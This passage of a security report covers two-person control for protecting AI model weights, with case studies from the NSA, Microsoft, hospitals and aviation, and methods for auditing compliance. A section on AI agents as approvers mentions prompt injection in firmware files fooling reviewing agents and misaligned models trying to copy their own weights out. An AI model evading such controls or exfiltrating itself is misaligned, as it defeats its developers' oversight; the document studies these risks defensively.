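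Someone who watches the session live can see each command and cut the connection. This is closer to two-person integrity, but the watcher sees only what reaches the screen. An administrator could start a prepared script with a harmless-looking name, or leave a program running after logging out. The watcher needs to be able to open any script before it runs, and the system should end every program the session started when the connection closes.

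Watching administrative sessions also takes much more time than approving them. At a site with 50 administrative jobs a day, ten-minute approvals would take about 3,000 hours a year, or 1.7 full-time people. Watching 50 one-hour sessions a day would take over 18,000 hours a year, or about ten people. However, someone who handles dozens of quick approvals a day may begin approving out of habit.

It is most practical to turn as many jobs as possible into exact commands and reserve live observation for work that nobody can specify in advance. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding environments in Weight Enclaves and allow only tested, cryptographically signed code. Administrators there could not improvise during a repair, and troubleshooting would be slower because every new diagnostic program would have to pass testing first.

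The table suggests how a site might divide the work. The choices are illustrative.

| Remote job | Control |
|---|---|
| Installing a known firmware release | Two approvals of the exact file and servers |
| Tracing an unknown fault | A competent colleague watches live, after the weights and keys have been removed |
| Copying or moving weights | Two approvals, one from a custodian, for an exact destination |
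| Using a master key | Three of seven holders |
| Disconnecting a suspect server | One person, with an immediate alert |
| Deleting logs or changing the approvers | Two approvals, one from outside the maintenance team |

In case both people are dishonest or mistaken, the SL5 draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which somebody would have to carry out of the hall under the physical two-person rule.

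### The NSA after Snowden

The largest known attempt to impose two-person control on administrators followed Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013).

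Alexander soon announced a "two-man rule". Under the rule, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Server rooms would stay locked, and only teams of two could enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing.

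Officials and reporters described the rule in different ways. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, said that administrators had to work with a colleague when accessing sensitive intelligence, according to Fox News, which suggests that the colleague would observe the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to implement 'two-man rule' in wake of Snowden leak* described a second person approving each attempt to access sensitive information. An agency could require observation without approval, or approval without observation, and the public accounts do not make clear which the NSA intended in each place.

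The agency also planned to have fewer system administrators to control. Alexander said it would replace about 90 percent of them with technology, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs*. Based on the earlier figure, about 100 would remain.

In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on the NSA's progress with the changes. The NSA had started 40 security initiatives after the leak and had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. Auditors chose seven that they considered high-risk and visited four sites. They found that the NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and two partly, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, but had failed to carry out the other three effectively.

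Server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, and the agency lacked guidance on managing keys. Even if two people entered a room together as required, either could then have opened a rack without the other's help. The agency had also not fully introduced software to monitor what privileged users did.

The auditors could not confirm that the number of privileged users, meaning everyone with more than ordinary access, had fallen. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had. The first figure it gave, shortly after the leak, came from a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. It then removed some users' privileges and made them reapply, after which the total rose steadily. The published report redacts the numbers, and privileged users include more than system administrators, so the audit cannot show whether the planned 90 percent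 cut took place.

The NSA accepted the recommendations but defended its record. It called its progress "a good news story" and argued that it had acted urgently and that nobody could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed on both points but thought the agency should still have had a plan for measuring completion. They also acknowledged improvements (Government Executive, 2017). The auditors did not choose the four sites by statistical sampling, so the results may not represent the whole agency.

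In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same finding. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to September 2021 still listed it as a significant outstanding problem, more than eight years after the announcement.

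The inspector general did not publish how many sites failed or what was wrong at each. Some may have needed only a minor correction. Even so, the agency had trouble making the rule work everywhere, despite having extensive powers to vet its staff, a large budget and a recent disaster to motivate it. An AI company with a few sites has an easier task, but it should not report the rule as fully implemented just because a director has ordered it.

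### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers could not log in to the systems themselves, so they worked through "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances.

An engineer opened a ticket describing the job, and an escort accepted it. The two then met online, where the engineer sent commands for the escort to enter into the defence system. Having the escort enter every command was strong supervision on paper, but according to ProPublica, many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers did. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One escort told the reporters that the escorts trusted the engineers' work was not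 malicious, "but we really can't tell".

The escorts did not meet the competence condition in these remote sessions. They had clearances and saw every command, but an engineer could have hidden something harmful in a change that looked routine. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had done so. A recording would have helped investigators afterwards only if they understood the commands better than the escorts did.

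Microsoft responded that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements. It said its global engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, escorts received training, and an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, said the experts under escort only gave guidance to authorised administrators, who did the work. Neither Microsoft nor the agency addressed whether an administrator who cannot judge the guidance provides any control over it.

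Within days of the report, Microsoft said that engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned Chinese involvement in those services and ordered a review. In August he announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, was requiring an outside audit of the escort programme, and had begun its own investigation.

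Banning engineers in one country removes an obvious route for pressure from that country's government, but it does not help an escort judge a command from an engineer anywhere else. An AI company that depends on a supplier's specialists would do better to require exact commands in advance, so that a qualified employee has time to study or test them. If nobody on its staff can understand a command, the company should run it first on a machine that holds no weights or keys.

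### What AI developers have said about access to weights

Several leading developers have publicly committed to multi-party approval, though mostly in a sentence or two. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a new model and said they included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorisation for access to model weights. Its policy at the time did not require ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, so the control was part of a system with a more limited aim than SL5.

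In a June 2024 article on securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party through an internal service called AccessManager. Permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. They resemble the short-lived credential described above but are much broader, because they cover access to a resource rather than one exact command.

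The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out a series of security levels. One of them would stop people outside the core research team from reaching raw weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business need. The restriction did not cover the core team. Versions published in 2025 refer to RAND's security levels instead.

The companies may have changed their controls since these documents appeared. The descriptions are also too brief for an outsider to judge how well the controls work. A customer or regulator would want to know whether the second person approves a single operation or weeks of access, what that person sees before deciding, and whether the administrators of the approval system can bypass it.

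### Whether an AI agent can be one of the two

An AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks on a computer, could act as the maintainer by diagnosing a fault and proposing a command, or as the second approver by checking a command that a person proposed. Companies have a strong incentive to try agents as approvers, since an agent could review 50 requests a day without the company having to staff a night shift.

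The best argument for an AI approver is its attention. It can read every line of a long script at three in the morning and compare each server name with the work order. It can also watch a whole session for a fraction of what the ten people in the earlier example would cost. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI insiders, note that language models are endlessly patient and can be put through many automated tests quickly. A site could test an AI approver with 3,000 malicious requests before trusting it, which no human approver would tolerate. If it caught all of them, its true failure rate on requests of that kind would probably be below 0.1 percent, but the test would reveal little about attacks that nobody had thought to include.

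The main technical objection to using AI agents in both roles is that they may share flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful change in 20. Two reviewers whose errors are independent would both miss only one in 400, but two copies of the same model might miss exactly the same changes, which leaves the rate at one in 20. Attackers can also try to cause such shared failures. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code containing inputs designed to compromise reviews by language models. A hidden instruction in a firmware file could mislead both the agent that proposes the update and the agent that approves it.

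Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which they compare to human colleagues noticing a potential insider among their peers. Models from different vendors should share fewer flaws, but they may have learned from similar data and could fall for the same trick. The paper also cites evidence that most mainstream models tend to be sycophantic, and that training a model to follow instructions can make it easier to manipulate. An approving model that gives way when an administrator insists has the same weakness as a junior technician paired with their manager.

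Making the agent independent of its administrator is even harder, because the administrator controls its instructions, its software and the key it uses to sign approvals. If the administrator also makes the request, one person can supply both approvals. Having another team run the agent would help, but that team would then be the real second party, and its members would need the same vetting as any other approver.

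An agent has a further conflict of interest when the operation involves the weights of its own model or a related one. The SL5 draft treats misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct insider threat because they might try to copy themselves out of the company. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat. Until a later version adds them, a site should not let a model approve access to its own weights.

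Accountability is the other main objection. A human approver risks dismissal or prosecution, and the NIST control, as copied on myctrl.tools, makes both people accountable for the change. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether AI systems could be meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable in their place. A company could name an employee who answers for the agent's decisions. The employee would then have a reason to test the agent well, but would not be reviewing the individual requests if they never see them.

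NIST and the SL5 draft both refer to two authorised "individuals", and the interviews and background checks for a SenL-5 custodian make sense only for a person. On the natural reading, an AI agent cannot count as either individual. If an agent proposes a change to a Weight Enclave, two people should still approve it, because the agent's proposal does not replace a human signature. Outside the enclaves, a company might accept one person and one agent for routine changes, but it should not call this two-person control.

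An agent can still add protection as a third reviewer that can block requests but not approve them. If it makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it, the worst it can do in that role is let through a request that two people have already approved, or delay a legitimate one. The site would need a way to overrule false alarms, and overruling one should require two people, including one who did not approve the original request.

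## How the rule fails, and how to check that it works

### A simple model of corrupt pairs

If one employee in 1,000 would steal given the chance, as assumed earlier, a team of 100 has about a 9.5 percent chance of containing at least one person who would (1 − 0.999^100). The team can form 4,950 pairs, but the expected number of pairs in which both members would steal is about 0.005 (4,950 × 0.001 × 0.001).

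Pairs with exactly one thief are about 2,000 times as common as pairs with two. Random pairing also puts a thief in the room about twice as often as lone work does, so it reduces theft only if the honest member prevents more than half of the attempts. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which could be much of the rule's value, since a thief who expects a colleague to notice may never try.

The model also treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, but one thief can recruit another. Without recruitment, the probability that the team contains two or more thieves is 0.46 percent. If a lone thief could find a willing colleague one time in ten, the probability of a corrupt pair would roughly triple, to 1.4 percent.

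An outsider can compromise a pair by threatening both people, even if everyone on the team is honest.

Letting technicians choose their own partners removes the rule's remaining protection against collusion. If managers draw pairs at random from 100 people, two particular conspirators have a one in 4,950 chance of sharing a given job. Over 5,000 jobs a year, they have a 64 percent chance of being paired at least once, but they cannot choose the job. If technicians pick their own partners, the conspirators can wait for the repair that gives them what they want.

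### Collusion and coercion

The main direct evidence on insiders who defeat security comes from case studies. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew lessons for nuclear sites from failures in banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units. They found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They selected cases to illustrate mistakes, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. It also does not compare sites with and without a two-person rule.

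The 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Northern Ireland tested the rule directly. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the men to help, and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the two with taking part willingly, and he was acquitted. The vault control worked as designed, because two authorised people did open the vault. A control outside the pair would have helped more. If an off-site manager has to confirm each entry, as at the root key facilities, kidnappers must find and threaten a third person.

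Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database from a 1990 RAND study of insider crime, which Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb, and the Russian security service said it had foiled them. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most countries that hold such material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

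The 10 percent figure may understate collusion at a site with a two-person rule. A thief who can work alone has no reason to take on a partner, and the figure comes without a count of how many sites required two people. The same RAND study attributed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to the guards, which is a reason to include guards in any review of who works with whom.

The clearest sign of collusion is that two people work together more often than the roster would produce. In a team of 100 with 5,000 randomly paired jobs a year, any two people would share about one job on average. The chance that any pair would share eight or more is about 5 percent. Repeated shift swaps towards the same colleague are another sign. Neither sign proves collusion, since two friends may swap shifts to share a car to work, but a manager should find out the reason. Coercion may leave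 no pattern, so a site depends on the threatened person having a safe way to report it.

### Whether more people can mean less security

Ten years before the case studies, Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding security forces at nuclear sites could increase the very risks they were meant to reduce. He identified three ways this could happen:

- **Common-mode error:** one fault brings down the whole system. A second aircraft engine can take over if the first stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In the same way, each extra guard is one more potential traitor.
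- **Social shirking:** people make less effort because they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected take greater risks. A manager might leave server racks unlocked because nobody is ever alone in the hall.

The murder of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 illustrates the first. Officials had strengthened security at her residence against attack from outside. Two of her guards, a long-standing favourite and a recent addition, conspired and killed her.

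Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought. He objected that the conclusion of the shirking argument depends on invented numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn suggested instead that each additional guard might multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is as follows.

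| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Two guards do better than one under both assumptions, so using a pair still makes sense even with the shirking Sagan describes. That shirking is a better argument against sending in five people and assuming that somebody will be watching.

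Bunn also pointed out that a two-person rule is only possible with a larger staff, and that Russian nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. But he agreed that hurried expansion can weaken vetting and training. He wanted researchers to settle the dispute with data from mock attacks, because nobody had published measurements of how guards' effectiveness changes with their number.

Ghaffarzadegan's conference paper *How a System Backfires* describes two other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, while Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe. The paper simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration could make security fall as guards were added, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a fall by itself but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The journal version (Ghaffarzadegan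 2008) also supported two of the three hypotheses.

The simulation cannot confirm that guards behave this way, because the effects are built into its equations. Its most useful result is that security fell when the number of guards grew but the capacity to control them did not. A data centre that doubles its pool of technicians to staff its pairs should therefore expand vetting and supervision as well.

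### What hospitals have learned about second checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. Researchers have watched thousands of these checks, so their data is the best available on whether a second person notices when the first does something wrong.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed some form of check for over 90 percent of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed" checks, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

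Mandatory double checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do an optional check, but the check itself may not explain the difference, because nurses who volunteer for one may be more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

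Koyama and colleagues (2020) searched the research published up to October 2018 and found 13 studies with usable figures. They rated only three as good quality, and none measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was little compelling evidence that double-checking significantly reduces errors. However, one of the good studies, in which observers watched 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56 percent lower when nurses double-checked.

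The experiment closest to a test of a watcher used 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient. Researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses caught the wrong dose 9 percent of the time with a single check and 33 percent with a double check. They caught the wrong drug 54 percent of the time with a single check and 100 percent with a double check. The experiment was too small to be conclusive, and the two groups handled different medicines, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that a second person catches an obvious substitution far more reliably than a wrong quantity. A 33 percent detection rate would also fall short of the 50 percent that a pair needs in the simple model above.

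*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, agrees that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible because hospitals have tested mostly primed checks, and weak results for those are a reason to make checks independent.

In the data-centre repair procedure described earlier, the doer reads a part's label aloud and waits for the watcher to agree. The watcher should also read the label and compare it with the store's record, rather than rely on the doer's reading, which primes the watcher to agree.

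### Inattention, rank and empty signatures

A watcher can look attentive throughout a job without understanding it, as Microsoft's digital escorts may have done. Inspectors can find this failure by comparing the names on a work order with the list of people qualified for that task, and by asking the watcher afterwards what the other person changed and why.

Qualified people also stop paying attention. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and set off several alarms at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. According to Bunn and Sagan, guards did not respond until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

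If a site's watchers never question anything over a long period, they are probably not checking. Suppose the person doing the work makes a noticeable slip in one job in 50. A watcher who looks properly has only about a 2 percent chance of finding nothing to report in 200 jobs.

Double checks are least reliable at the steps that take the most thought. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses completed the double check at least 90 percent of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30 percent of the time when calculating the dose. Similarly, two people servicing a server might always confirm the slot number but seldom work out whether a firmware result is right.

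Deference to rank is harder to measure. The review cites qualitative research in which junior nurses did not correct mistakes by senior colleagues, and observers in the simulated-patient experiment saw this happen. If the record of stopped jobs shows that senior technicians often stop juniors but no junior has ever stopped a senior, the juniors are probably holding back. Good pairing rules reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because people also defer to experience and confidence.

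A signature doesn't prove that the signer watched the work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and warned that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. To detect signatures given without watching, a site can record the time of each mark on the script. If the watcher ticks 14 steps in the last 20 seconds of a two-hour repair, the marks are not evidence that the watcher checked each step as it was done.

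The hospital studies all concern mistakes, which colleagues probably detect more often than deliberate acts by the same staff. A nurse who has picked up the wrong drug wants a colleague to notice, while a thief tries to avoid notice and can choose a moment when the watcher is tired or looking elsewhere. The results may therefore overstate how often a watcher would catch a thief. They also leave out the thefts that a watcher's presence would prevent, because people can't be deterred from mistakes they don't choose to make.

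### The second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft in France, killing all 150 people on board. In response, the European aviation safety agency temporarily recommended three days later that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit, or take equivalent measures (EASA (2015)). When one pilot left, a cabin crew member would usually take their place.

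The agency then asked the industry whether the measure worked. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. To limit the pilots' weight, analysts took a subset of 268 responses that included every response from an airline, authority or trade association. In this subset, 165 respondents did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents named risks such as distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The agency cautioned that the results might not represent the sector. The survey also collected opinions, which cannot establish whether the rule would have stopped a crash.

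In July 2016, EASA let each airline decide, after a risk assessment, whether to keep the two-person cockpit rule. German airlines dropped it in April 2017. Their association said that the rule did not increase security and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). AP reported that one of those risks was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door".

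EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026, when its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* again recommended, but did not require, two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The agency cites experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, and among European airlines that kept the rule voluntarily. It concludes that the policy has not created risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, but does not publish figures that would let others check this.

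The 2026 recommendation also has a new main aim, which is to protect against a lone pilot falling ill. The second person must be able to work the door, raise the alarm and recognise obvious incapacitation, but does not need to understand what the pilot is doing. This role is closer to a safety buddy than to two-person integrity. It could still have helped on the Germanwings flight, where the captain needed somebody to open the door.

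Deliberate airliner crashes are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether the two-person cockpit rule works. Experience with the rule is better evidence about its side effects. A crew member who goes to the cockpit leaves the cabin one person short, and EASA tells airlines to assess what happens in the cabin during that time. A data centre that takes its second technician from the control room should likewise assess what happens there while the technician is away.

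### Exceptions that become routine

Rules often fail gradually, as staff get used to small departures. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation detectors outside its vault. Work in a neighbouring building set off the more sensitive one on Thursdays, so staff switched it off every week. The insiders all knew this, which made that detector largely pointless. At another Russian site, American auditors photographed a security door that staff had propped open on the day of the audit. At Y-12, the cameras that guards needed to assess alarms had been broken for months.

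People usually have an understandable reason for breaking the rule. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip double checks because of interruptions, time pressure and crowded rooms, because they think the risk is low, or because no second nurse is available, a problem that discipline does not fix. Training, visual reminders and barcode systems improved adherence in some studies, but only four of the 14 studies tested such measures, and the results were inconsistent.

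Exceptions have probably become routine if the same reason keeps appearing in the log, or if most of them come from one shift or supervisor. A "temporary" exception with no end date is another sign. Managers should respond by fixing the cause, for example by adding a qualified technician to the night shift. They should also remove requirements that serve no purpose, because people who routinely ignore a silly rule are more likely to ignore a serious one. One security specialist whom Bunn and Sagan quote guessed that at least 30 percent of security rules in any large organisation are pointless or worse.

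### Comparing the records

An inspector can start by checking whether separate records give the same account of each job:

1. Each work order names two people, and the door records show that both entered before the work began and stayed until it ended.
2. Each entry to the hall has a matching work order or another approved reason.
3. Entrance footage shows the people whose badges opened the door.
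4. Each seal number that appears or disappears belongs to a job, and the stock of unused seals is correct.

The second comparison matters because someone who enters for an improper purpose may not create a work order, and an inspector who starts only from the work orders would miss that visit.

Software can compare badge records with work orders for all 5,000 jobs a year and leave people to investigate the mismatches. Checking footage and seals takes more time, so it is more practical to check a sample. Where the SL5 draft's camera ban applies, footage can show who went in but not whether they stayed together.

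Inspectors should take the records directly from each system, because the people under inspection may be able to alter a copy. Inspectors should also keep their plans where those people cannot see them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation.

Matching seals are weaker evidence than they seem. In a study that Bunn and Sagan cite, researchers defeated all 120 types of seal they examined, taking about five minutes on average and using methods that the usual inspections would have missed. Inspectors need training on the particular seal, and an intact seal should not excuse a gap in the door records.

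### Unannounced tests, interviews and near-violations

A test can show whether a watcher is paying attention, which records cannot. A tester might give a pair a replacement part whose serial number does not match the work order and see whether the watcher objects. The equipment used should hold no weights or keys, and someone senior must know about the test so that guards do not treat it as a real attack.

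Tests don't work if staff know about them in advance. In January 2004, the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that the guard contractor at Y-12 had cheated on mock attacks for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. They also replaced less prepared guards with better ones. The contractor received top ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. The team running a test should be independent of the team being tested, and nobody's bonus should depend on a perfect score.

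Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that realistic insider tests are very difficult, because some would endanger safety or the testers. A small number of tests also gives an imprecise result. If watchers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 percent. A site needs to keep testing for a year or two before it can estimate with much precision how often its watchers catch errors.

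Inspectors can use interviews to explain what they find in the records and tests. They can speak to the two members of a pair separately and ask each person when they last stopped a job, what their partner did at a particular step, and which part of the rule is hardest to keep. People will answer the last question honestly only if they do not expect to be punished for minor lapses.

Colleagues often know about problems that never reach a manager. In one study of insider computer sabotage, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour by 97 percent of the insiders before they acted. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and spoke openly of militant views. None of his fellow union members appears to have reported it, although the rules required them to.

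A site should also count near-violations, such as a partner who starts to leave and turns back at the door. Under the Air Force's test of opportunity, such a lapse falls just short of a violation. A rise in reports can mean worse behaviour or better reporting. To tell which, the site can compare the reports with the door system's count. If the system recorded 40 moments when one person was nearly or briefly alone, and staff reported ten of them, staff are reporting about a quarter of these lapses.

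### How many jobs to review

If 2 percent of jobs break the rule, a randomly chosen job has a 0.98 chance of complying, and the chance that *n* random jobs all comply is 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls below 5 percent at 149 jobs, so an inspector who reviews 149 random jobs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The table gives the sample size for other violation rates.

| Share of jobs that break the rule | Jobs to review for a 95% chance of finding one |
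|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reviewing 149 jobs at 20 minutes each takes about 50 hours. The figures are for sites with a large number of jobs. A site with only 300 jobs a year, six of which break the rule, would need to review 117.

If all 149 sampled jobs comply, the inspector can be fairly confident that the violation rate is below 2 percent. At a site with 5,000 jobs a year, a rate just below 2 percent would still mean nearly 100 violations. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the inspector can detect only half of them from the records, a true rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and the inspector would have to check 299 jobs to be equally confident.

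Someone outside the maintenance team must draw the sample at random, because a manager who chooses the jobs can leave out those that broke the rule. Inspectors can then add a separate sample wherever they suspect trouble. For example, if all 100 violations happened among 500 night jobs, one night job in five would break the rule, and checking 14 of them at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

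Sampling is good at finding habits but is likely to miss a single theft. If one of 5,000 jobs was a theft, a sample of 149 would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Investigating every mismatch between records is a better way to catch thieves, so the site should automate the comparison of records and not rely on sampling alone.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should choose the dates, watch at least one night repair and speak to technicians without their managers present. The table lists the evidence to demand and reasons to doubt it.

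| Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The written rule, with its rooms, jobs and exceptions | It does not require both people to understand the work |
| Original door and occupancy records | The maintenance team offers a summary instead |
| Task qualifications for both people on each sampled job | Anyone with a badge qualifies for any task |
| Pairings and shift swaps | A few pairs do most of the sensitive work |
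| Scripts with a time for each mark | The watcher's marks all come at the end |
| Jobs that somebody stopped, and who stopped them | There are none, or only senior staff stop jobs |
| Exceptions and the inspections that followed | The same reason recurs, or inspections are missing |
| Seal numbers and the count of unused seals | Inspectors cannot describe an altered seal |
| Results of unannounced tests, including failures | Nobody has ever failed, or staff knew the date |
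| Near-violations from staff and from the door system | The system recorded dozens and staff reported none |
| The method for choosing jobs to review | A manager picked them |
| Changes made after earlier findings | The same problem appears in successive audits |
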